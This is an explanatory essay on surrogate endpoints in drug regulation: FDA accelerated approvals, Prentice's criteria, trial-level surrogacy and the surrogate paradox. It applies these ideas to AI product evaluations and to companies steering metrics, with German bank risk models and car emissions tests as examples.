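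The pattern recurred in REDUCE-IT. After a year, median LDL cholesterol had risen by 10.2% in the mineral-oil placebo group, compared with 3.1% in the Vascepa group. Paul Ridker and colleagues then looked at other blood markers in *Effects of Randomized Treatment With Icosapent Ethyl and a Mineral Oil Comparator* (2022). C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, had risen by a median of 21.9% in the placebo group, according to The Hospitalist, while the markers in the Vascepa group had barely changed.

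*Do patients benefit from omega-3 fatty acids?* replies that the changes were tiny in absolute terms. C-reactive protein rose from 2.1 to 2.8 milligrams per litre, still well below the baseline of 4.3 in a well-known statin trial. Health Canada estimated from statin research that the extra LDL cholesterol might account for about a tenth of Vascepa's apparent benefit. An FDA statistician told the 2019 panel that the rise was unlikely to invalidate the main result, because overturning that result would take a 20% increase (Healio, *FDA panel unanimously supports CV event risk reduction indication for icosapent ethyl*, 2019).

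These estimates make it unlikely that the mineral oil explains the whole benefit. But they can't establish how much of the benefit is real, because they predict heart attacks from blood measurements, and that kind of inference had just failed for triglycerides. Another trial, STRENGTH, tested a mixture of omega-3 fatty acids against corn oil and stopped because it was unlikely to show a benefit. But it differed from REDUCE-IT in both the drug and the placebo, so either could explain the different result. Ridker and colleagues suggested a second trial of Vascepa with a placebo other than mineral oil.

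### Aducanumab and a late change of endpoint

The FDA started with a surrogate endpoint for Vascepa and later demanded a hard one. It did the reverse for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the US company Biogen, moving from a measure of how patients were coping to a surrogate.

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it on about 3,300 people with early disease in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. The main endpoint was an 18-point scale on which clinicians rate a patient's memory, judgement and ability to manage daily life. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. Seven months later, after analysing data that had arrived in the meantime, it announced that the high dose had worked in EMERGE.

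*Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein et al., 2022) reports the results of EMERGE and ENGAGE. Over 78 weeks, patients on the high dose in EMERGE declined by 0.39 points (22%) less than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did no better than those on placebo. The drug removed a large amount of amyloid in both trials, so the trials gave conflicting evidence on whether removing amyloid helped.

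Biogen and FDA staff worked through this conflict together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by two US House committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in the year to July 2020. The committees could not establish the full number because the FDA had not documented all its contacts. Biogen and the FDA also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, which would normally receive separate ones. An FDA statistician thought the evidence did not show that the drug worked, and the House investigators concluded that the joint document did not adequately represent the disagreement inside the agency.

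In November 2020, ten members of the FDA's advisory committee said EMERGE could not serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked, and one was uncertain. The committee never voted on amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, because FDA officials said at the meeting that they were not using it as one. In June 2021 the FDA still granted the drug accelerated approval, on the ground that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, and three committee members resigned.

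According to the House report, the FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months and then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review. The report called the process "rife with irregularities". The FDA answered that its own review had found the contacts with Biogen appropriate, and that frequent discussions with companies are part of its job. The investigators had internal documents, so their account of the procedure is fairly strong. It is harder to show that the collaboration caused the approval, since patient groups also pressed for the drug and senior officials outside the joint work took part in the decision.

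Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug, for reasons it said had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. It also ended the trial that was supposed to confirm a benefit, so whether the drug helps patients will probably remain unknown. Results for a related drug give amyloid some support as an endpoint. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) found that lecanemab cleared amyloid and slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, or 0.45 points on the same scale.

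A special protocol assessment would have helped little here, because Biogen and the FDA already had a sensible endpoint before the trials began. The problem arose after the results were in, when the agency accepted a different endpoint.

### How often do the confirmatory trials succeed?

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs, so these drugs provide the best record of how such approvals turn out. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals granted between 2013 and 2017, each for one use of one drug. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%).

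The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of them (63%) to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years. The 29 conversions exceed the 20 because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions among approvals granted between 2013 and 2023. Nineteen were based on longer survival and 21 on a longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died. Seven were based on how many tumours shrank, in some cases together with how long they stayed smaller, and the FDA granted one despite a negative trial.

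An earlier study, *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim, 2019), found a lower rate of benefit, with confirmatory trials showing longer survival for 19 of 93 approvals (20%). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later study also counted improvements in quality of life and left out approvals that were too recent to judge.

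Neither study shows the remaining drugs are useless. Some trials were unfinished, and in others patients on the comparison treatment switched to the new drug when their cancer grew, which can hide a survival benefit. But a patient who takes a drug with accelerated approval cannot assume that anyone will find out whether it helps, even after the approval becomes permanent.

Collaboration as close as that on aducanumab may be unusual. In a report published in January 2025, the inspector general of the US health department examined 24 drugs with accelerated approval and raised concerns about the FDA's handling of three, including aducanumab. The agency appeared to have followed its normal process for the other 21. That is reassuring about procedure, but the normal process can still rely on a weak surrogate endpoint.

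### Changes in 2025 and 2026

After the aducanumab affair, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. Under draft guidance from January 2025, "under way" means that the trial should have a realistic completion date and already be enrolling patients. Amarin had faced a similar condition a decade earlier. Its REDUCE-IT trial suggests that the condition is useful because fewer patients will accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor.

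In August 2025 the agency published another draft, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials*, asking sponsors of randomised cancer trials to record deaths and check for signs of harm, even if the main endpoint is a surrogate such as tumour growth. Such a trial may be too small to prove that a drug extends life, but it could reveal a large increase in deaths, like the one in CAST. Draft guidance from January 2026 adds a surrogate for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Sponsors may seek accelerated approval by showing that sensitive tests can no longer find cancer cells after treatment.

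The FDA has moved towards more co-design for rare diseases, which may have only a few hundred patients and often have no accepted endpoint. Its Rare Disease Endpoint Advancement pilot runs until September 2027. The agency selects up to three proposals a year and gives each sponsor up to four meetings to develop a new endpoint, which can be a surrogate. In return, the sponsor must let the FDA publish details of the endpoint, even before the agency approves the drug. Outside scientists can then criticise the endpoint while there is still time to change it, which they generally cannot do with a special protocol assessment.

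Two further policies lower the amount of evidence required. In September 2025 the FDA said it might approve drugs for very rare genetic diseases, typically with fewer than 1,000 US patients, based on one trial without a control group plus supporting evidence such as biological measurements. The sponsor must request this before its main trial begins. Two months later, agency leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to a patient's own mutation, and draft guidance followed in February 2026. Developers must show that the treatment hit its biological target and that patients improved.

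With so few patients, a large trial may be impossible, and an untreated child with a fatal mutation has little to lose from a mistaken approval. The FDA also requires the cause of the disease to be known, which makes the biological argument stronger than it was for triglycerides or amyloid. But it is still an argument about mechanism, and without a control group it will be difficult to tell a modest benefit from the natural fluctuations of a disease doctors have rarely seen.

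## When does a better score mean less harm?

Extra heartbeats and triglycerides were good predictors of which patients were at risk but poor predictors of which drugs would help them. Before trusting a surrogate to judge new treatments, a regulator needs evidence from many similar treatments that larger improvements in the surrogate went with larger reductions in harm. It needs the same kind of evidence before relying on a chatbot's refusal rate.

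### Why correlation is not enough

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), a review of surrogates that had misled researchers, Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Grey hair, for example, predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't help anyone live longer. A correlation across patients shows who is likely to do badly, but a regulator needs to know what happens to patients when a drug changes the surrogate.

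Trials of early HIV drugs show that a score can improve without a reduction in harm. Researchers often judged the drugs by their effect on CD4 cells, immune cells that become scarcer as the disease advances. Fleming and DeMets describe 16 large trials that also recorded whether patients developed AIDS or died. Treatment helped in eight of them, and CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of those eight. But the counts also improved in six of the eight trials in which treatment did not help. Treatment therefore helped in only 7 of the 13 trials in which CD4 counts improved.

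A surrogate can fail in several ways. It may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in the harm. The disease may cause harm by several routes, and the drug may block only the one that runs through the surrogate. Or the drug may harm the patient in a way unrelated to the disease. Fleming and DeMets think this last explanation is usually the most plausible. Such effects are also hard to guard against, because researchers rarely look for effects they don't expect.

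Sodium fluoride, for example, increases bone density, and women with denser bones have fewer fractures. In a four-year trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35%. The women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, while the placebo group had 24. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle.

Surrogates can also make a good drug look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get repeated infections because their immune cells cannot kill bacteria. Researchers planned a short trial to see whether interferon-gamma restored that ability, then extended the trial to count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill bacteria, so the shorter trial would have led the researchers to abandon it.

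### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard under which a surrogate is valid for a given treatment if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the hard endpoint. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out four conditions for checking this and illustrated them with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 people who were losing their sight to macular degeneration. The question was whether vision at six months could stand in for vision at one year.

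1. The treatment affects the surrogate. At six months, 54% of patients on interferon and 37% on placebo had lost at least two lines on an eye chart.
2. The treatment affects the hard endpoint. At one year, 54% on interferon and 38% on placebo had lost at least three lines. The drug was harmful.
3. The surrogate predicts the hard endpoint. Of the patients who had lost two lines at six months, 80% went on to lose three by one year, compared with 17% of the others.
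4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment makes no further difference. Among patients who had lost two lines at six months, 81% on interferon and 79% on placebo had lost three by one year. Among the others, the figures were 23% and 14%.

The fourth condition is the most important because it requires the treatment's whole effect on the hard endpoint to show up in the surrogate, which leaves no room for a hidden side effect. It is also very hard to establish. Buyse and Molenberghs treated it as met here because the remaining differences were not statistically significant. But the second comparison included only 105 patients, too few to rule out a real gap between 23% and 14%, or a larger one.

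The second condition requires evidence that the treatment affects the hard endpoint, and a regulator with that evidence no longer needs the surrogate for that treatment. The result does not automatically carry over to the next drug, because the criteria concern one treatment at a time. A 2024 checklist for reporting trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

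The fourth condition has a subtler problem. Suppose frailty both worsens patients' surrogate scores and makes them more likely to die. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same score may then mean comparing frail people with robust ones. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that this kind of statistical adjustment is not equivalent to controlling the surrogate in an experiment. A surrogate can therefore pass Prentice's test without being the reason the treatment works.

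### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox is the case in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. It sounds contradictory, but simple addition is enough to produce it:

total effect = effect through the surrogate + effect that bypasses the surrogate

Suppose that suppressing extra heartbeats saves one life per 100 patients, but the drug's direct toxicity to the heart kills 5.7. The net effect is 5.7 − 1 = 4.7 extra deaths per 100 patients. This split is invented, but the total matches the gap in death rates that CAST reported in 1989. Nobody knows whether suppressing the beats helped a little, did nothing or did harm, and the trial's result is compatible with all three.

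A second drug that suppressed the extra beats equally well without being toxic would save one life per 100, but a count of extra beats could not distinguish it from the first drug.

Cholesterol treatments are a real example of effects that offset each other. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that together lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A large trial later found that the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Lower cholesterol was therefore a good sign with simvastatin, but researchers could infer almost nothing from it about whether the earlier treatments, as a group, reduced deaths.

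The paradox can also arise without any side effect, if the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients but worsens it in others for whom it matters more. Suppose a drug removes extra heartbeats from 60 patients in whom they were harmless and causes them in ten patients in whom they are deadly. The average number of extra beats falls, but deaths rise. Even a randomised trial cannot fully identify these patients, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the treatment (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*).

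*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together are enough to rule out the paradox. Patients with better surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes, whether or not they are treated. The treatment must not make any level of the surrogate harder to reach. Among patients who reach the same surrogate value, those on the treatment must do at least as well as those off it. If encainide and flecainide met the first two conditions, they must have failed the third.

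Checking the third condition requires outcomes from patients who took the treatment, but a surrogate is meant to remove the need for those outcomes. Better prediction does not solve this problem. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models that predict heart failure from an electrical trace of the heart. Such a model may be very accurate for untreated patients and still misjudge a drug that affects the heart in a way that does not appear in the trace. Dean and colleagues suggest collecting real outcomes for a small number of patients and using them to correct the predictions.

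### Trial-level surrogacy

A surrogate can still be useful when the treatment has a side effect. If every drug of a certain type caused the same 0.5 deaths per 100 patients, the ones that suppressed more beats could still be better, and a regulator could allow for the 0.5. The surrogate can mislead when the side effect differs from drug to drug or grows along with the effect on the surrogate. Regulators can find out whether this happens by comparing many treatments.

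Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, turned this idea into a measure. For each past trial, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the hard endpoint. Trial-level surrogacy is the squared correlation between these two effects across trials, written R²:

R² = (covariance of the two effects)² ÷ (variance of effects on the surrogate × variance of effects on the hard endpoint)

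R² runs from 0, when effects on the surrogate don't help a straight-line prediction of effects on the hard endpoint, to 1, when they predict them perfectly. Suppose a developer makes five updates to a chatbot, which raise its refusal rate by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points. If injuries per million conversations fall by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, R² is 1. If they fall by 6, 4, 10, 4 and 6, R² is 0, even though every update reduced injuries, because larger rises in refusals don't tend to come with larger falls in injuries. R² would also be 1 if injuries rose by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so anyone who relies on it needs to check which way the line slopes.

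One trial, however large, supplies only one pair of effects. A researcher who divides one by the other and applies the ratio to the next drug can't tell from that trial how much the ratio varies. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, cites a minimum of ten trials but had only two, so the researchers divided the hospitals into 28 regional groups and treated each as a small trial.

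Buyse and colleagues did something similar in 2000. They had four trials in advanced ovarian cancer and split the two largest by hospital, which gave them 50 units. The treatment's effect on the time until the cancer grew predicted its effect on survival very well, with an R² of about 0.94. But all four trials compared the same two drug combinations, so the result shows that the relationship held from hospital to hospital and is weaker evidence about a new drug that works differently. For the macular degeneration trial, they used the number of letters each patient could read and found an R² of 0.69 across 36 centres. They judged vision at six months too unreliable to replace vision at one year, although the eye-chart version had appeared to meet Prentice's criteria.

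The contrast between results for individual patients and results across trials is sharpest in breast cancer. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose cancer had disappeared had recurrences, or other events the trials counted, at 44% of the rate of the other patients. But across trials, drugs that made more tumours disappear were hardly more likely to prevent recurrences (R² = 0.03).

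One likely reason is that doctors adjust treatment based on the surrogate. A patient who still has cancer at surgery may get more aggressive treatment afterwards, which can make up for a weaker first drug. The FDA accepts tumour disappearance as a basis for accelerated approval in these patients, which seems a reasonable compromise if the later evidence arrives.

Other surrogates do much better. In trials of drugs given after surgery for one type of early breast cancer, the effect on survival without a recurrence predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. This is partly because the surrogate counts deaths as well as recurrences. But it also gives results much sooner, since a fifth of patients had a recurrence or died within about six years, whereas it took about 13 years for a fifth to die.

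A surrogate that predicts an outcome well can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, an analysis of ten trials found an R² of 0.98 between treatments' effects on cancer growth and their effects on survival. At that time, few treatments were available once the cancer started growing again. A more recent analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues present this as an example of how better later treatments can weaken a surrogate, since survival comes to depend less on the first drug. The two analyses covered different trials, so other differences may have contributed.

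### Applying the test to AI products

Companies that build products on language models, the technology behind chatbots, face a similar choice. They can quickly score a new version of a product on a set of test tasks, or they can run an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users the new version and the rest the old one, and compare the outcomes. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks when the scores are good enough to skip the A/B test. The paper treats each product change as a drug trial, with the test score as the surrogate. The outcomes are commercial, such as whether a support chatbot solves a customer's problem, but the mathematics would be the same for injuries.

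Developers usually validate a test by checking that its automated grader agrees with human graders, or that it ranks models as people would. Neither check shows that changes which raise the score will also improve the outcome. Schultzberg proves that passing Prentice's test at the level of individual users, the equivalent of patients in a clinical trial, doesn't show this either.

The proof uses two invented sets of product changes. In the first, each change raises the score by one or two points, and a coin toss decides whether the outcome improves or worsens by one point. Each change affects the outcome only through the score, because a higher score is good for users after heads and bad for them after tails. Each change meets Prentice's conditions exactly, but a higher score doesn't help predict whether the outcome improved. In the second set, every change improves the outcome by exactly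 as much as it raises the average score. But each user's score is a noisy measurement, so knowing which version a user had still helps predict that user's outcome, and Prentice's fourth condition fails. A surrogate can therefore be valid for individuals without being valid across trials, and vice versa.

Trial-level surrogacy is harder to measure than it looks from the formula, because the effects on the score and on the outcome are both estimates. In Schultzberg's example of a support chatbot, the true R² is 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the observed variation is real. For the outcome, the error variance equals the true variance, so only 50% is real. With enough data, the company would find an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and might discard a useful test.

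The remedy is to estimate the size of the errors and subtract it. In simulations with 200 past changes, this removed most of the bias. But the correction can also make a test look far too good. If the company uses the same user sessions to calculate the score and the outcome, the two errors may be correlated. In one simulation where they were, the estimate averaged 0.98 when the true value was 0.60. The estimate can also be too high, even reaching 1, when the company has kept only the changes that passed an earlier check. A regulator that receives such a figure from a developer would need to ask about the missing changes.

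Even with an R² of 0.6, the company could decide on few changes without an A/B test. Suppose it will release a change on the score alone only if the chance that the change fails to help is at most 10%, and will drop one only if the chance that it would have helped is at most 10%. In the same example, it could release 14% of changes and drop 6%, but the other 80% would still need an A/B test. That share would be 57% with an R² of 0.9 and 97% with an R² of 0.3. These figures assume that the effects follow a bell curve and that the company knows the true relationship, so a real company would probably do worse.

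Bias in an automated grader could also mislead a regulator. Schultzberg considers a grader that recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If it recognises only 87% of good answers from the new version, perhaps because of their style, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of a quarter of a point. A grader that favours the new version's style could make a decline look like an improvement. Adding more test questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

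The second error is to mix different kinds of change. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes, and within each group the two measures have an R² of 0. Combining the groups raises the R² to 0.81, only because one group does better on both measures. Comparisons between whole models are an extreme case. If a new model beats an old one at almost everything, almost any test will seem to predict how well the models serve their users, but this is little help in judging whether one safety filter works better than another.

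Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site that had tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. A language model scored the headlines for how clearly they showed what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R² was 0.023. The relationship was so weak that a new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one, on a 100-point scale, to be safe to use without an A/B test.

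The model was judging clarity, and a vague headline may attract more clicks than a clear one, so this is not strong evidence against AI tests in general. Noise does not explain the result, because both measurements were fairly precise. The score was a decent measure of clarity, but clarity had little to do with clicks.

### Why audits need to be random

Suppose a company has a test with a good record and starts releasing high-scoring changes without A/B testing them. It still A/B tests changes with middling scores, but it no longer learns how the high-scoring ones affect users. If its engineers then find ways to raise the score without improving the product, high scores will become a less reliable sign of improvement, and the remaining A/B tests may not reveal this.

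Schultzberg proves that whatever A/B tests show about changes with middling scores, the failure rate among high-scoring changes could be anything from 0% to 100%. Better statistics cannot fix this, because the necessary data do not exist. To get them, the company has to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise have released on their scores alone. If it chose the sample itself, it could pick the changes it was most confident about, and the results would be weak evidence about the rest.

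In a simulation, a company accepted a 10% risk that a change it released based on its score would not help users. Partway through, large improvements in the score began to bring smaller benefits and eventually harm. The share of these releases that failed to help rose to 31%, or about six in each period. The company noticed the problem in 1.7% of runs when it monitored only its remaining A/B tests, and in 96% when it also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the releases. With the extra tests, it typically noticed three or four periods after the problem began, and the number of bad releases from the start of the problem fell from 59 to 23 per run.

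Auditing 40% of releases is a lot, and a lower rate would also work, but more slowly. An audit need not delay a release, since the company can keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison. The nearest equivalent in medicine is the confirmatory trial after an accelerated approval.

The method is easiest to use when the outcome is common. Every conversation with a support chatbot either solves the customer's problem or doesn't, so a few thousand may be enough to compare two versions. But if a chatbot causes one serious injury per million conversations, auditors would need more than 20 million conversations with each version to have a good chance of detecting that an update had doubled the rate.

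## Does company involvement make a metric worse?

A metric can fail for two reasons. Good proxies for harm may be so hard to find that regulators would often pick bad ones even without company involvement, or companies may steer regulators towards measures on which their products do well. If the first explanation is right, regulators who excluded AI developers from the choice would lose their expertise and gain little.

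CAST can't show which explanation is right, because either could produce a failed metric. If difficulty alone explains the errors, they should be about as common whoever pays for the research, and they should not consistently favour the company. If companies steer the choice of metric, the errors should favour them, most of all where they have the most to gain. Ideally, the same people would measure the same thing twice, once when the answer affects their profits and once when it doesn't. Clinical trials rarely allow that comparison, but a change in German banking rules did.

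### Trials that companies pay for

In 2006, the researchers Ridker and Torres compared trials of heart treatments published in three leading medical journals between 2000 and 2005. The new treatment did better in 49% of the 104 trials funded by nonprofit bodies and 67.2% of the 137 funded by companies, according to HealthDay's *For-Profit Funding May Bias Clinical Trials*. For drugs alone, the figures were 39.5% and 65.5%. Trials with surrogate endpoints were more often positive regardless of who funded them.

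Research on other diseases has found the same pattern. In 2012, Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, combined 48 earlier comparisons of company-funded studies with others. The company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. Both groups had a similar risk of bias from their methods, so poor methods do not explain the gap. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes Cochrane's 2017 update, which drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same results.

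A favourable choice of endpoint could produce this pattern, but so could a weak comparison treatment or a habit of leaving failures unpublished. Companies may also pay for large trials mainly when they expect a drug to work, while public funders pay for them when doctors disagree. Company trials would then succeed more often even without bias. MDedge reported that Ridker and Torres found "minimal" evidence of publication bias, because the journals had printed plenty of trials that found no difference. That shows the journals were willing to print such results, but not how many trials were never submitted.

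Eleven years later, *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) looked directly at endpoints in 509 trials published in the same three journals between 2013 and 2015. Companies used a surrogate as the main endpoint in 26% of their trials and nonprofit funders in 20%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

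That comparison mixes drug trials with trials of surgery, diet and counselling, which companies seldom fund. In the published counts for drug trials alone, 31 of 117 company-funded trials (26%) used surrogates, compared with 11 of 93 nonprofit-funded trials (12%). Companies therefore used surrogates about twice as often, though they may have been studying different diseases. The true gap could be wider, because Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado describe the time before a cancer grows as a hard endpoint rather than a surrogate, and companies fund many cancer trials.

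They also compared the size of the effects using odds ratios, which divide the odds of a good outcome on the new treatment by the odds on the comparison treatment. In drug trials with surrogate endpoints, the average odds ratio was 4.10 when companies funded the trial and 1.66 when nonprofit bodies did. If half the patients on the comparison treatment did well, those ratios would mean that about 80% and 62% did well on the new drug.

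For drug trials with hard endpoints, the averages were 1.55 and 1.29. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado report no difference here and conclude that surrogates account for most of the companies' advantage. Their figures don't quite support the claim of no difference. The confidence intervals barely touch (1.43 to 1.67 and 1.18 to 1.43), and if the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Companies still have an advantage with hard endpoints, though it looks much smaller.

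Companies may be choosing surrogates that their drugs affect especially strongly. But only 11 nonprofit drug trials used surrogates, and a large effect on a surrogate isn't necessarily a problem. None of these studies checked whether companies' surrogates predicted hard endpoints less well than other sponsors' surrogates did. The studies also compare trials by who funded them, not by whether a regulator had agreed the endpoint with the sponsor, so they are only indirect evidence about co-design.

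Company-funded studies do not always report larger benefits, either. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal experiments on statins, studies without company funding reported larger benefits. This may be because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if it overestimates the drug's benefits. Even so, 18 of the 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the other 28.

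### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses when borrowers fail to repay. Capital protects depositors and taxpayers, but banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany implemented in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Banks designed the models and supervisors approved them, much as an AI developer might write a test for a regulator to approve.

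*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied what happened next. Of the 1,603 German banks in its data, 45 large ones adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, typically over about five years. During that time, a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others, and it reported estimates for both.

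Between 2008 and 2012, the banks were much too optimistic about loans when their capital depended on the estimate. They predicted that 1.76% of these loans would default within a year, and 2.59% did. They were somewhat too pessimistic about loans when nothing depended on the estimate, predicting that 2.62% would default when 2.17% did.

The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks at once. If only one bank's capital depended on its estimate, that bank put the firm's risk of default 22–29% lower than the other bank did in the same year. Poor modelling is an unlikely explanation. Banks had to start with the models they had the most data for, and those models were slightly better at telling which borrowers would default, even though they set the overall level of risk too low.

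The banks' errors were largest for the borrowers that looked safest, where a small cut in the estimated default rate reduces required capital most under the Basel formula. In the safest-looking quarter of loans, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06% and the true rate was 0.53%, about nine times as high. In the riskiest-looking quarter, the true rate was only 1.2 times the prediction. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same firm. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

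Behn and colleagues think the banks knew that the loans they reported as safer were not actually safer, because the banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on those loans and 7.9% on the others. The researchers had to infer these rates from other records, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

A more innocent explanation is that a firm tends to get the best loan offer from whichever bank's model gives it the lowest risk estimate, so each bank collects customers whose risk its model underestimates. This fits the findings that banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio switched to the new rules, and that errors were larger for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues can't rule this explanation out. They also doubt that models built by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted their lending to those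 too. They may be right, but the study can't test this because no German supervisor built such a model.

This is much better evidence of steering than the drug trials provide, because it compares the same banks with and without a stake in the answer. But it doesn't show that designing the models was the harmful part, because the banks also chose the customers, entered the data and produced the estimates. They might have done less damage if someone else had controlled those steps. A later agreement, Basel III, still lets banks use their own models but sets a minimum for their estimates of default and limits how much capital the models can save them.

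### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has long compared the official figures with the fuel use that drivers report on a German website. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars registered in 2016 about 37% more.

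The EU began to replace the test in 2017, and the gap dropped to about 8% for cars registered in 2018. Then it started to grow again. The carmakers' trade association objected that the ICCT's data were not fully representative, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The objection was reasonable, because the data came from a website that drivers choose to use. But new cars now carry meters that record their fuel use, and data from about 8 million of them put the gap at 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023, compared with only 11–12% in the drivers' reports for those years.

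Manufacturers determine the official values in laboratory tests (Clean Energy Wire, 2024), so they help run the test. The size of the gap between laboratory and road figures doesn't show how far they also shaped the written procedure. Its growth is more informative, because a test that was merely crude should have been about as wrong in 2016 as in 2001. The EU adopted its emission limits in 2009, which made a low laboratory figure more valuable, and carmakers probably found changes that lowered it without lowering road emissions as much. Some of the growth may have other causes, such as wider use of air conditioning.

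Carmakers could have done the same with a test that regulators had written alone. Keeping companies out of the choice of a metric does not stop them from designing products around it.

The test for plug-in hybrids, which run on either petrol or a rechargeable battery, has a different weakness. In 2023 these cars emitted about five times their official CO₂ value, mainly because the test procedure assumes that owners drive on electricity far more than they do. An accurate laboratory measurement can therefore still produce a wrong official value. The EU plans to correct the assumption in 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

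These gaps make the policy look more successful than it is. Díaz and colleagues found that the official average for new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the on-road estimate by 1%. The EU can now detect these gaps. According to the European Environment Agency, EU law requires the European Commission to use the meters to check that the official values stay representative.

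### Why regulators need what companies know

A regulator that refuses a company's help usually ends up with a cruder metric, and companies can exploit that too. Before Basel II, German banks had to hold the same share of capital against almost every loan to a company. A bank could earn more by lending to the riskiest firms, since they paid higher interest and their loans required no extra capital. Basel II was meant to fix this, but only the banks had the detailed records needed to estimate the risk of each loan. Supervisors could not see the interest rates on the loans, which turned out to be a better guide to risk than the estimates supervisors had approved.

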